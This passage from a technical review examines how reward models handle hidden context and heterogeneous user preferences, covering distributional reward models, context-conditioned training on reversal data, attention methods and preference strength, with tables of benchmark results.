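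Without weights or context, no method can reliably recover average utility from single choices. Suppose response A has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, B has a utility of 3 for half the users and −1 for the rest, so B is better on average. In another, B has a utility of 1 for half and −3 for the rest, so A is better. If everyone picks the response they value more, both populations split evenly and produce identical data.

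Repeated choices by the same person can separate such cases if the choices are noisy enough to vary. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/g, where g is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect. Ordinary data has few repeats. In a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, users had cast fewer than three votes each on average, and those votes covered different questions.

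### Is one person's strength comparable with another's?

Weighting the votes assumes that a gap of 4 in the second group represents a preference twice as strong as a gap of 2 in the first. If the second group's gap of 4 equaled less than 3 on the first group's scale, A would have the higher average utility.

Choices alone can't show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. Bradley-Terry measures the utility gap between two responses relative to the randomness in a person's choices, so someone who answers more consistently seems to care more. Aiyer and Shao assume that all users' choices are equally random. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate average utility from choices and response times, and assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Comparing preference grades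 across annotators requires them to mean the same thing by "much better", and the evidence on how people use rating scales makes that doubtful.

The best argument for counting strength is that votes don't show how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but could deprive a poorer student of the chance to attend college.

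Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure based only on rankings can meet a short list of basic fairness and efficiency conditions. Echenique and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes that utilities can't be compared between people. If they are comparable, they can be averaged.

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting strength also rewards exaggeration. Under a scaled loss with weights of 1 and 3, an annotator can triple their influence by marking every preference "much better". Win rates can be manipulated too, though this takes some strategy, unlike exaggerating a grade. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, X's supporters could put X first by falsely voting for Z over Y, which would cut Y's win rate from 65% to 35%.

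Average utility also isn't the only reasonable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies users' utilities together, is higher for the response that is worth the same to everyone.

On balance, preference grades are a weak basis for overruling a majority, because they reflect annotators' grading habits as well as their stakes. The case for overruling it is stronger when there is independent evidence of the stakes, as with the grants. Often there is no need to choose between the majority and the minority, because a chatbot that knows the user's situation can mention grants to the students who need them and leave them out for others. Comparing people's utilities is necessary only when everyone must get the same answer.

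The distortion from pooling votes may also be small in some datasets. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices between money now and money later, made by 98 people. They measured how closely each estimate's direction matched the average person's preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain Bradley-Terry levelled off at about 0.993, and adding response times raised this to 0.998.

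### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which give each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted chance of winning is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to σ. Responses that people disagree about should get a large s, however much data there is. A categorical version instead predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities. The means still can't be treated as average utilities, because the impossibility result applies to every method that uses only comparisons.

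To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A low r² means that much of the variation in utility comes from something other than the responses. A test of this on Anthropic-HH used the dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, first separately and then together.

| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², categorical |
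|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, with the criterion hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Hiding the criterion lowered r² in both versions. However, a model could usually guess the criterion from the prompt in the original data, so the researchers had made the problem harder by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite criterion. There is also no fixed threshold for r². A value of 0.53 corresponds to a hidden criterion in one version and a single known criterion in the other, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same model.

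Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both criteria preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. The categorical model preferred it in 32.1% when it ranked responses by their mean predicted utility, but in only 13.4% when it ranked them by the first percentile. The categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

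This caution could wrongly penalize responses that a minority badly needs. Information about Pell Grants is slightly unwelcome to many users and very valuable to a few. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the large benefit to those few would increase s and lower the first percentile, as if some users were badly harmed.

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real disagreements between annotators. Standard Bradley-Terry models gave similar reward gaps to pairs that divided annotators and pairs they agreed on. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the predictions less confident, but still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. The team's own distributional model identified divided pairs better, raising AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one, and guessing gives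 0.5.

A distributional model can show developers that people disagree about a response, but Pitis and colleagues object that it leaves the preference unresolved. They propose making the context explicit, which would let developers serve each user separately or decide openly how to combine the groups' preferences.

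## How is a reward model trained to take context into account?

The usual method is to write the context into the reward model's input. The network reads the prompt, the context and one response, and training applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to the scores:

L = −log σ(r(x, z, chosen) − r(x, z, rejected))

Here x is the prompt and z is the context, such as "the user is a doctor". The reward model scores both responses with the same context, so the context affects the loss only if it changes the two scores by different amounts.

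Pitis and colleagues created training data that a model can't fit without using the context. They also worked out how much of a reward model's error comes from judging the responses and how much from inferring the context. Several later studies build on this work.

### Two sources of error

A prompt often leaves the context open. Let p(z) be the chance that the context is z, and let U(z) be the true utility gap between two responses in that context. Pitis and colleagues take the right overall gap to be the average, Σ p(z)U(z). A reward model that works in the same two steps has its own guess q(z) about the context and its own reward gap Δ(z), so its overall gap is Σ q(z)Δ(z). Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)Δ(z) splits the difference between the true gap and the model's gap into two sums:

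Σ p(z)(U(z) − Δ(z)) + Σ (p(z) − q(z))Δ(z)

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

error ≤ Σ p(z)|U(z) − Δ(z)| + Σ |p(z) − q(z)| × |Δ(z)|

The first term is the error in judging the responses when the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context.

Suppose a user asks about a drug's side effects and can be given a technical answer or a plain one. Doctors ask 30% of the time and prefer the technical answer by 3. Patients ask 70% of the time and prefer the plain answer by 2. The true average gap is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, in favour of the plain answer. A model that estimates the gaps as 2 and −2 and assigns the two groups equal probability gets an average of 0, an error of 0.5. The bound is 1.1, the sum of 0.3 for judging the responses and 0.8 for guessing the context. It is larger than the actual error because the two mistakes partly cancel.

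If there is a single true context c and the model predicts g, the second term becomes |Δ(c) − Δ(g)|. If the model mistakes a nurse for a doctor but gives both the same reward gap, this term is zero.

With no context to guess, all the error in the bound comes from judging the responses. If the context is "The preferred response is B", judging the responses is trivial, but guessing the context is as hard as the original problem. Useful contexts lie between these extremes. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible responses, which would make it efficient to pay annotators to label contexts as well as preferences.

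The bound doesn't prove this, because it holds for any set of contexts, including useless ones. It also measures error against average utility, which makes sense across groups of users only if their utilities are comparable.

### Data in which every preference reverses

The bound is useful in practice only if a model can judge responses well once it knows the context. To train and test this ability, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which each preference is paired with one that has the opposite winner.

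One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers the nutritional value of pineapple and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers sales and the effect on the pizza industry. The first should win if the criterion is nutritional and historical fact, and the second if it is economic impact. The dataset also expresses these contexts as scenarios, with a student writing for a nutrition class in one and preparing for a business competition in the other.

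GPT-4 Turbo generated the data from about 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer. For each prompt, it wrote two criteria and two responses. It was instructed to make the criteria specific and to avoid direct opposites such as "short" and "detailed". It then checked the examples and rejected weak ones, wrote scenarios of up to 100 words, and checked again. This left 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, each with two contexts.

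The researchers judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. This is good evidence that the labels are clear, though the judges had designed the data and the filtering had removed doubtful cases. The agreement doesn't show that real users often have these preferences.

The responses may also be unusually easy to match to their contexts. Both pizza essays are single paragraphs that state what the essay will cover, and the word "economic" appears in the second criterion, scenario and response, so a model could get this example right by matching words.

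Reversal matters because it makes every other clue useless. If a model can't see the context, the two examples for a prompt contribute

−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest at a gap of zero. Length, fluency and general quality can't lower the loss further, because whichever response they favour loses half the time. In ordinary data with criteria attached, the same response often wins under any reasonable criterion, so a model can do well without reading the criterion.

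When the same two responses appear with one context that favours A and another that favours B, the model ranks both examples correctly only if the effect of the context is larger than the difference in general quality. Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher in general, and the context moves that gap by 0.4 in either direction. A then leads by 1.4 in the context that favours A and by 0.6 in the one that favours B, so the model still gets the second example wrong.

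### What the training achieved

Pitis and colleagues started with an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral and trained it in one pass over about 34,000 comparisons. Most of these covered one randomly chosen criterion and one randomly chosen scenario for each training prompt. The other 13,333 were ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback with generic contexts such as "Overall quality" or "N/A", presumably so that the model would still work without a specific context. Training took about eight hours on one A100 chip.

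The table shows accuracy. The first three tests and Preference Bench include their own contexts, but in Preference Bench one response is usually better regardless of the criterion. The researchers added contexts to the other datasets.

| Test | Before training, no context | Before training, with context | After training, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal data, criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
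| Reversal data, scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | 89.4% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| HHH | 89.1% | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench | 81.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, contexts written with the answer visible | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

On the reversal data, a model that prefers the same response whatever the context gets half the examples right. If models rarely switch in the wrong direction, the fraction of prompts on which a model switches correctly is about 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. By this measure, the original model switched correctly on only about half of the scenario prompts, and the trained model did so on about 92%.

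The result on Multifaceted Bench is the most convincing because the training used none of its data. The benchmark has 918 comparisons in which a system prompt (a standing instruction to the assistant) determines which response is better. The 10.8-point gain amounts to about 99 comparisons, far more than chance would explain. But these examples are synthetic too.

The scores on the reversal data should be interpreted more cautiously, because the test examples came from the same procedure as the training examples. The trained model's 98.5% on criteria is slightly above the researchers' 97%, but the human score is based on 100 judgments and has a 95% interval of 93.7% to 100%. The trained model also beat GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 74.8% on scenarios it had generated. But GPT-4 Turbo had to rate each response separately in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the researchers broke ties at random, so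 the comparison understates its ability.

Training on different data supports the idea that reversal is what matters. Pitis and colleagues instead trained on 40,000 comparisons from the training set that accompanies Preference Bench. Those comparisons all had criteria, but the criteria seldom changed the winner. After this training, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 64.1% on Multifaceted Bench but rose from 74.9% to 79.8% on the reversal scenarios.

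The method also worked on a smaller model. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model improved from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench, about level with the untrained Mistral model.

### Smaller gains on ordinary benchmarks

The gains on ordinary preference data are much smaller. HHH, a set of human judgments about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, has only about 220 comparisons, so the gain of 1.4 points means about three more correct answers.

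On RewardBench, the trained model gained 3.8 points, but it scored 2.0 points higher than the original even when neither had any context, so about half the gain isn't due to better use of context. The researchers also wrote quite revealing contexts, one for each part of the benchmark. For the part that tests refusals of dangerous requests, the context says that the response should refuse. A developer could write such a context only after recognizing that the request was dangerous.

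For the 90.9% figure on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' votes, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts after seeing which response the user had preferred, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-4 Turbo saw both responses but not the user's choice, the trained model scored 78.1%, slightly below the original model's 79.3%. With 1,000 comparisons, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

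In the unleaked version, GPT-4 Turbo first chose the better response and then wrote a criterion to justify its choice. A reward model that followed the criterion perfectly would reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's choices, including its mistakes about what the user wanted. The leaked version removes that limit and shows that the trained model follows a correct criterion better than the original does, even on real responses. In terms of the bound, training reduced the error in judging responses, but the error in guessing the context remained.

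### Reversal with real responses

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, built reversal data from 10,794 real comparisons on everyday and creative topics. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would favour the first and another that would favour the second. Such criteria are plausible because both responses were usually good. In a sample of 50 pairs, annotators found both acceptable more than 92% of the time.

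A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without the criteria scored 50% across the two directions, as expected. With the criteria, accuracy depended heavily on how the model compared the responses. The table shows average accuracy in tests on new topics and new kinds of criteria. Some tests removed criteria or added irrelevant ones.

| Model | New topics | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, asked to judge by the criteria | 75.7% | 69.7% |
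| Trained with Bradley-Terry, scoring each response separately | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Trained to read both responses and pick the winner | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to judge by the criteria | 84.6% | 83.3% |

Reading responses side by side is probably more useful for real responses because they differ less clearly than responses written to satisfy two different criteria. Jia and colleagues argue instead that a criterion such as "detailed responses with in-depth analysis" makes sense only as a comparison. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model could give more detailed responses higher scores without seeing the alternative. The model trained by Pitis and colleagues scores responses separately and does very well on its own data.

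A model that reads both responses could also learn a shortcut. Its input shows which response comes first, so if GPT-4o tended to phrase the criteria for first responses differently, the phrasing alone could reveal the answer. The smallest model trained this way scored only 61.6% and 51.8%, so any such cue must be hard to find. Testing the model on the criteria with the responses removed would show whether it relies on the phrasing.

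Picking a winner is enough for ranking chatbots, which was the study's purpose, but it is less convenient for reinforcement learning, where the algorithm needs a score for each response.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, keep separate scores but use the context in another way. They first train several scoring heads on preference pairs without contexts, so that different heads can learn different tastes. The predicted chance of a win is a weighted average:

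P(A beats B) = w₁σ(Δ₁) + w₂σ(Δ₂) + …

A small network then learns to set the weights from the context. For each labelled example, the method (with a temperature of 1) multiplies each head's weight by the probability that head gave to the observed choice, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two heads start with equal weights and gave probabilities of 90% and 30% to the observed choice, their new weights are 75% and 25%. The network trains on these new weights as targets.

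This method needs relatively few examples with contexts, because the heads have already learned from ordinary data. Shen and colleagues report that it matches fully supervised methods. But the context can only change how much weight each head's learned preferences get. If no head distinguishes nutritional facts from economic ones, no set of weights will pick the right pizza essay.

### Do models follow the context they are given?

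Pitis and colleagues tested whether models use the context at all by adding two instructions to ordinary comparisons. Under the "nonsense" criterion, the response should make no sense and its rating should be random. Under the "negative" criterion, the response should be a bad example, and poor responses should get higher ratings. The table shows how often each model still preferred the response that won in the original data. The target is 50% for the nonsense criterion, and lower is better for the negative criterion.

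| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 71.8% | 59.7% | 71.9% | 46.7% |
| Prometheus-2, 7 billion | 68.5% | 87.6% | 61.8% | 71.1% |
| Mistral reward model before training | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral reward model after training | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
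| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 45.2% | 28.9% | 35.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

Prometheus-2's developers trained it specifically to judge responses by stated criteria, but it mostly made its usual choices on Preference Bench even when told to rate at random.

The negative criterion is the better test. The nonsense criterion is ambiguous because a model could reasonably score nonsensical responses higher instead of scoring at random, which might explain Llama's 28.9%. With the negative criterion, a model that fully followed it would reverse all its usual choices. The trained Mistral model agrees with Chatbot Arena users 77.2% of the time without context, so reversing every choice would lower its agreement to 22.8%. Its agreement with the negative criterion was 51.8%, about halfway between the two.

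A reward model that ignores a blunt instruction to prefer bad answers is unlikely to respond properly to a subtle instruction, so the blunt one is useful even though no developer wants a model that prefers bad answers.

Models also follow a context more readily when it agrees with their usual preferences. In the tests by Jia and colleagues on new topics, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% when the criteria favoured the response the user had chosen, but 89.3% when they favoured the other. After training on both kinds of criteria, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% and 97.5%.

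With a longer context, a model also has to find the relevant part. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models user profiles with about 200 statements about values and four about style. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full one. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under those conditions. Even so, the same comparisons became much harder when the relevant statements were mixed with others. When a user's values and preferred style favored different responses, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style.

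Context can also consist of examples of a user's earlier choices. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in such examples, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. Of the predictions that had been correct, 85.95% stayed the same. Some should stay the same, since some responses are better for almost everyone. But on one dataset, models trained without the examples could fit only 48 to 50% of their training comparisons, while models trained with them fitted 97% or more. The models clearly used the examples, but apparently not the labels. The researchers suspect that the models relied on other cues, such as the user's earlier questions.

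Their remedy stores each example in the network's weights instead of its input. If k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, the update to a weight matrix W is

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is a step size and v is a direction derived from the layer that produces the score. For a new response with representation k, this adds ηv(k⁺·k − k⁻·k) to the matrix's output. A response that resembles the chosen one moves in one direction, and a response that resembles the rejected one moves in the other. Swapping the labels reverses the sign, so the network can't easily ignore them. Accuracy was up to 5.85 points higher than with earlier methods. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also steers a reward model with example comparisons, but keeps them in the input.

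Reward models also have trouble judging responses that should be based on a supplied document. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most open-weight models and specialist reward models scored only slightly above 50% on ContextualJudgeBench, where a good response has to stick to a given document. Many favoured the shorter response, and they often preferred an attempted answer to a statement that the document didn't contain one.

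### Attention to the conversation

Reward models can neglect even the conversation that comes before a response. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, use "context" to mean this conversation, including the user's latest question. They trained a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, then deleted the conversation piece by piece, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it deleted, 68.5% with 90% deleted and 61.8% with 97% deleted.

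The model can therefore judge many pairs almost entirely from the responses. But the test exaggerates how little the model uses the context. Dou and colleagues also found that the passages relevant to judging a response tend to come near the end of a conversation, and the test deletes those last. The final 10% often includes much of the user's latest question.

They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a network takes in information from other tokens. When the model computes its score at the last token, 60 to 89% of the attention goes to markers at the start and end of the conversation, depending on the layer. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the response and gives too little attention to the conversation. Their figures don't support this contrast, because the conversation gets at least as much attention as the response in six of the seven groups of layers.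 The last token's attention is also an incomplete measure of how much the model uses the conversation, since the response's tokens have already taken in information from it.

Their case studies have a different weakness. In one, a response with tips for switching to a plant-based diet scored 3.06. After the researchers changed the user's question to one about reducing environmental impact, the same response still scored 2.91. But scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the 2.91 would show that the reward model neglected the context only if a better answer to the new question scored lower.

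The reversal data avoids this problem because it compares two responses to the same prompt. On the scenarios, the reward model trained by Dou and colleagues failed to switch for 81% of the samples, while the original Mistral model failed for an estimated half, as calculated above. The Mistral model had learned from a wider range of data, and its input included an explicit instruction to score based on the given context. Either difference could explain the gap.

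Their remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms for each response to the loss:

L = −log σ(Δ) − (β/2)(Z(chosen) + Z(rejected)) + (γ/2)(J(chosen) + J(rejected))

Z is the average attention to relevant parts of the conversation, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread. Training raises Z and lowers J, so attention to those parts increases without concentrating on a few tokens. GPT-4o identifies the relevant parts by checking ten equal segments of each conversation. The researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.2.

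It is unclear how the method computes Z, because the text describes it as normalized attention, where the weights sum to 1, but the formula uses the raw values before normalization. A network could raise the raw values for every token at once without shifting any attention.

On data from other sources, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.80% to 60.74%, with gains of 1.6 to 2.4 points on each of the four test sets. WARM, an existing method that averages the weights of several reward models, reached 60.05% without changing attention. AttnRM's improvement is consistent but small, and not much larger than WARM's.

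The effect on trained assistants looks larger. GPT-4o compared assistants trained by PPO using AttnRM against assistants trained using the standard reward model, on 100 prompts per task. AttnRM's assistant won 38 and lost 22 on helpfulness, won 36 and lost 20 on harmlessness, and won 62 and lost 29 on summarization. The largest gain was on summarization, which makes sense because judging a summary requires reading the original. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter base model. Only the standard reward model was tested on the reversal data, so it is unknown whether more attention makes a model switch its preference when the scenario changes.

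*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) reports a similar pattern, with accuracy holding steady until about 80% of the text is masked. Zang attributes this to the one-directional design of language models, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. But the score comes from the last token, which can attend to everything before it. To fix the problem, Zang trains the reward model to copy the attention patterns of a smaller model that reads in both directions and sees both responses together. Excluding ties, assistants trained with this reward model won 61 to 66% of comparisons against assistants trained with a standard one.

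Changing the training data looks more promising than changing the attention mechanism. Reversal training raised accuracy on scenarios by 21 points without any change to the architecture, though nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model.

### When the context does not settle the choice

A clear context doesn't always settle which response is better. If the criteria are accuracy and warmth, and each response is better on one of them, the choice depends on which criterion matters more. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave language models the exact scores of two responses on several criteria, but no rule for trading one criterion off against another. Six open-weight models handled the easy cases correctly, such as those where one response was at least as good on every criterion. But in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner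 9 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. In all 577 cases where the choice stayed the same after the responses swapped places, the models chose the response that was ahead on more criteria, although the instructions had explicitly ruled out deciding that way.

A reward model has to score every response, but it can indicate uncertainty by giving two responses nearly equal scores. The reversal data doesn't train it to do this, because GPT-4 Turbo kept an example only if the context clearly favoured one response. A model trained on the data learns which response should score higher in each context, but the data contains no cases where the context leaves the responses evenly matched.

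## Where can context come from, and can strength help to infer it?

Context can come from a written principle, a user profile or a user's earlier choices. In theory, preference strength should help a model learn a user's tastes from fewer choices. The only test on real people covered here, a small study of food choices, measured strength by response time instead of grades.

### Written principles

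The simplest way to supply context is to have a developer or user write down what a good response should do. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge responses by principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information".

They took the principles from written feedback on 40,821 pairs of responses, with up to three comments on each response. A language model listed the principles each comment mentioned, decided whether the response met them, and quoted the words supporting its decision. The researchers kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised a similar one. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three people checked 126 of the results, and their majority view agreed with the language model 88.9% of the time.

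The reward model has 70 billion parameters. It reads a prompt, one response and one principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". The score is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If "Yes" has a probability of 90% and "No" has 10%, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. A score of zero always means the two answers are equally likely, so unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores have a fixed meaning across prompts.

The table compares this model with a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on similar preference data, with the same prompts and responses. JudgeBench mostly tests whether a model can recognize correct answers. PrincipleBench has 487 comparisons in which three annotators agreed that only one of the two responses met a given principle.

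| Model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | – |
| Many principles in training, "accuracy of information" in every test | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 | – |
| Many principles in training, one chosen for each test category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 91.6 |

Only some of the gains come from context. Written feedback contains more information than a choice between two responses, and the researchers picked a suitable principle for each test category. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the lead over plain Bradley-Terry shrank from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 points on JudgeBench.

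The clearest benefit was on the hard part of RM-Bench, where accuracy rose by 16 points. On the easy part, where style favours the right answer, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 85.5%. One would expect this from a model that relies less on style.

On PrincipleBench, the lead is only 2.1 points, or about 10 comparisons, even though the Bradley-Terry model is not given the principle. A response that meets the principle would usually be the better one without it too, so this benchmark is a much weaker test of context than the reversal data.

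The method leaves out strength. Wang and colleagues dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response had met only partially, because annotators may mean different things by words such as "slightly". The score therefore reflects how sure the model is that a response meets the principle, so a response that clearly meets a trivial principle still scores highly.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps some information about preference strength. Its 8-billion-parameter model reads a principle, a prompt and several responses together, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. Four language models supplied the training labels, with scores from 1 to 5. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, training penalizes the model more for swapping the first two responses than for swapping the last two.

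The researchers tested the model on RABench, their own benchmark, with 50 principles that were not in the training data. It scored 81.9%, compared with 71.3% for the Qwen model they started from and 82.5% for GPT-4.1.

Results on other benchmarks are weaker. Yu and colleagues report 86.4% on RM-Bench, but Wang and colleagues give 83.1% after correcting how the categories are averaged. On JudgeBench, the model picked the right response 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders only 62.6% of the time, below the plain Bradley-Terry model's 68.9%. Reward models that score each response separately avoid this position bias.

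### Profiles inferred from choices

Users rarely write down their preferences, but a model may be able to infer them from their choices. Pitis and colleagues tested this by generating profiles for five simulated users. GPT-4 Turbo chose between responses in the reversal dataset as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then read some of these choices and wrote a profile to explain them. The context-aware Mistral reward model used this inferred profile to predict the user's choices on new prompts. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over three samples of choices.

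| User | No context | 2 choices | 8 choices | 32 choices | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 51.2% | 67.8% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

Two choices gave 40% of the benefit of the true profile, and 32 choices gave 85%. But users 3 and 4 account for more than 70% of the average gain from 32 choices. Their tastes conflicted with the reward model's defaults, so without context it was usually wrong about them. Reversing its predictions for these two users would have raised the overall average accuracy to 65.5%, slightly more than it achieved with two choices. The model learned more than this reversal from the larger samples, since it reached about 76%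 for both users.

A general description of a person often doesn't settle a particular choice. Even with the true profile, the reward model mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. With a specific criterion or scenario, the same model was right more than 96% of the time.

Real users would probably be harder to model. The simulated users came from the same family of language models that inferred the profiles, and they chose between responses written to differ clearly. Real users also have less history to learn from. In PRISM, a dataset of real people's judgments of chatbot responses, people made about 19.5 comparisons on average, and some made only about 10, according to *EXACT* (2026).

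With so few choices available, it would help to learn more from each one. Pitis and colleagues used only the winners, but a preference grade could add information. Suppose a user cares about detail either a lot, with a reward gap of 4 in favour of a detailed response, or a little, with a gap of 1. The first kind of user would choose the detailed response 98% of the time and the second 73%, so seeing that choice once multiplies the odds that the user cares a lot by only 1.3.

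A "much better" label would be far more informative. With the cut-offs from the earlier ordinal regression example, the first kind of user would give that label 50% of the time and the second about 5%, so seeing it multiplies the odds that the user is of the first kind by about 10. Without grades, a user would have to choose the detailed response about eight times in a row to shift the odds that far.

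Grades matter less when the possible profiles favour opposite responses. If the gap is either 2 or −2, a single ungraded choice multiplies the odds by about 7. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of user mean the same thing by "much better". In practice, a model would have to learn each user's grading habits too, which takes more data.

### Example comparisons in the input

A model can also read a user's earlier comparisons without turning them into a written profile. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, reward models mostly ignored which response had won in such examples, and simple changes to the prompt didn't help.

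Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that there is a deeper problem, because the choices themselves leave out information about strength. They assume that each response has measurable features and that each person gives every feature a weight. They aim to infer a new person's weights from example comparisons without retraining the model.

Their theory covers a simplified network with one layer of attention. It's easiest to follow with one feature, such as detail, when one response always has exactly one more unit of it than the other. The person's weight θ then equals the reward gap. The network does three things:

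- It records each choice as 1 if the more detailed response won and −1 if it lost.
- It averages these numbers. With many examples, the average approaches tanh(θ/2), the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.
- It multiplies the average by a number U, which it learned in training, to get the predicted gap.

In the table, U is 2.16, which is correct for a person with a gap of 1.

| True gap | Average choice | Predicted gap | Predicted chance of winning | True chance | Average choice divided by average time |
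|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 84% | 88% | 4 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 89% | 98% | 8 |

The average choice can't go above 1, so it barely changes as strong preferences become stronger. No single value of U is right for everyone. Sun and colleagues prove that with several features as well, the predicted probabilities can stay wrong for some people no matter how many examples the network is trained on.

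They conclude that adapting to new people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", even for more expressive networks. The proof doesn't support this, because the limitation is in the network, not the data. An average choice of 0.96 means the detailed response wins 98% of the time, and taking the log-odds of 98% recovers the true gap of 4. A network that could compute log-odds would therefore recover the gap from choices alone. With several features, different weights still produce different win rates, as long as the examples vary in every feature.

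If people always pick the response they value more, their choices alone don't identify the reward, because doubling all of a person's weights would change none of their choices. With noisy choices, the difficulty is practical, since a handful of examples is too few to distinguish a 95% win rate from 99%.

Response time solves the problem for the simplified network. Under the drift-diffusion model, with the thresholds that Sun and colleagues use, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly 2θ, as the last column of the table shows. This ratio doubles when the gap doubles, so a single multiplier works for everyone.

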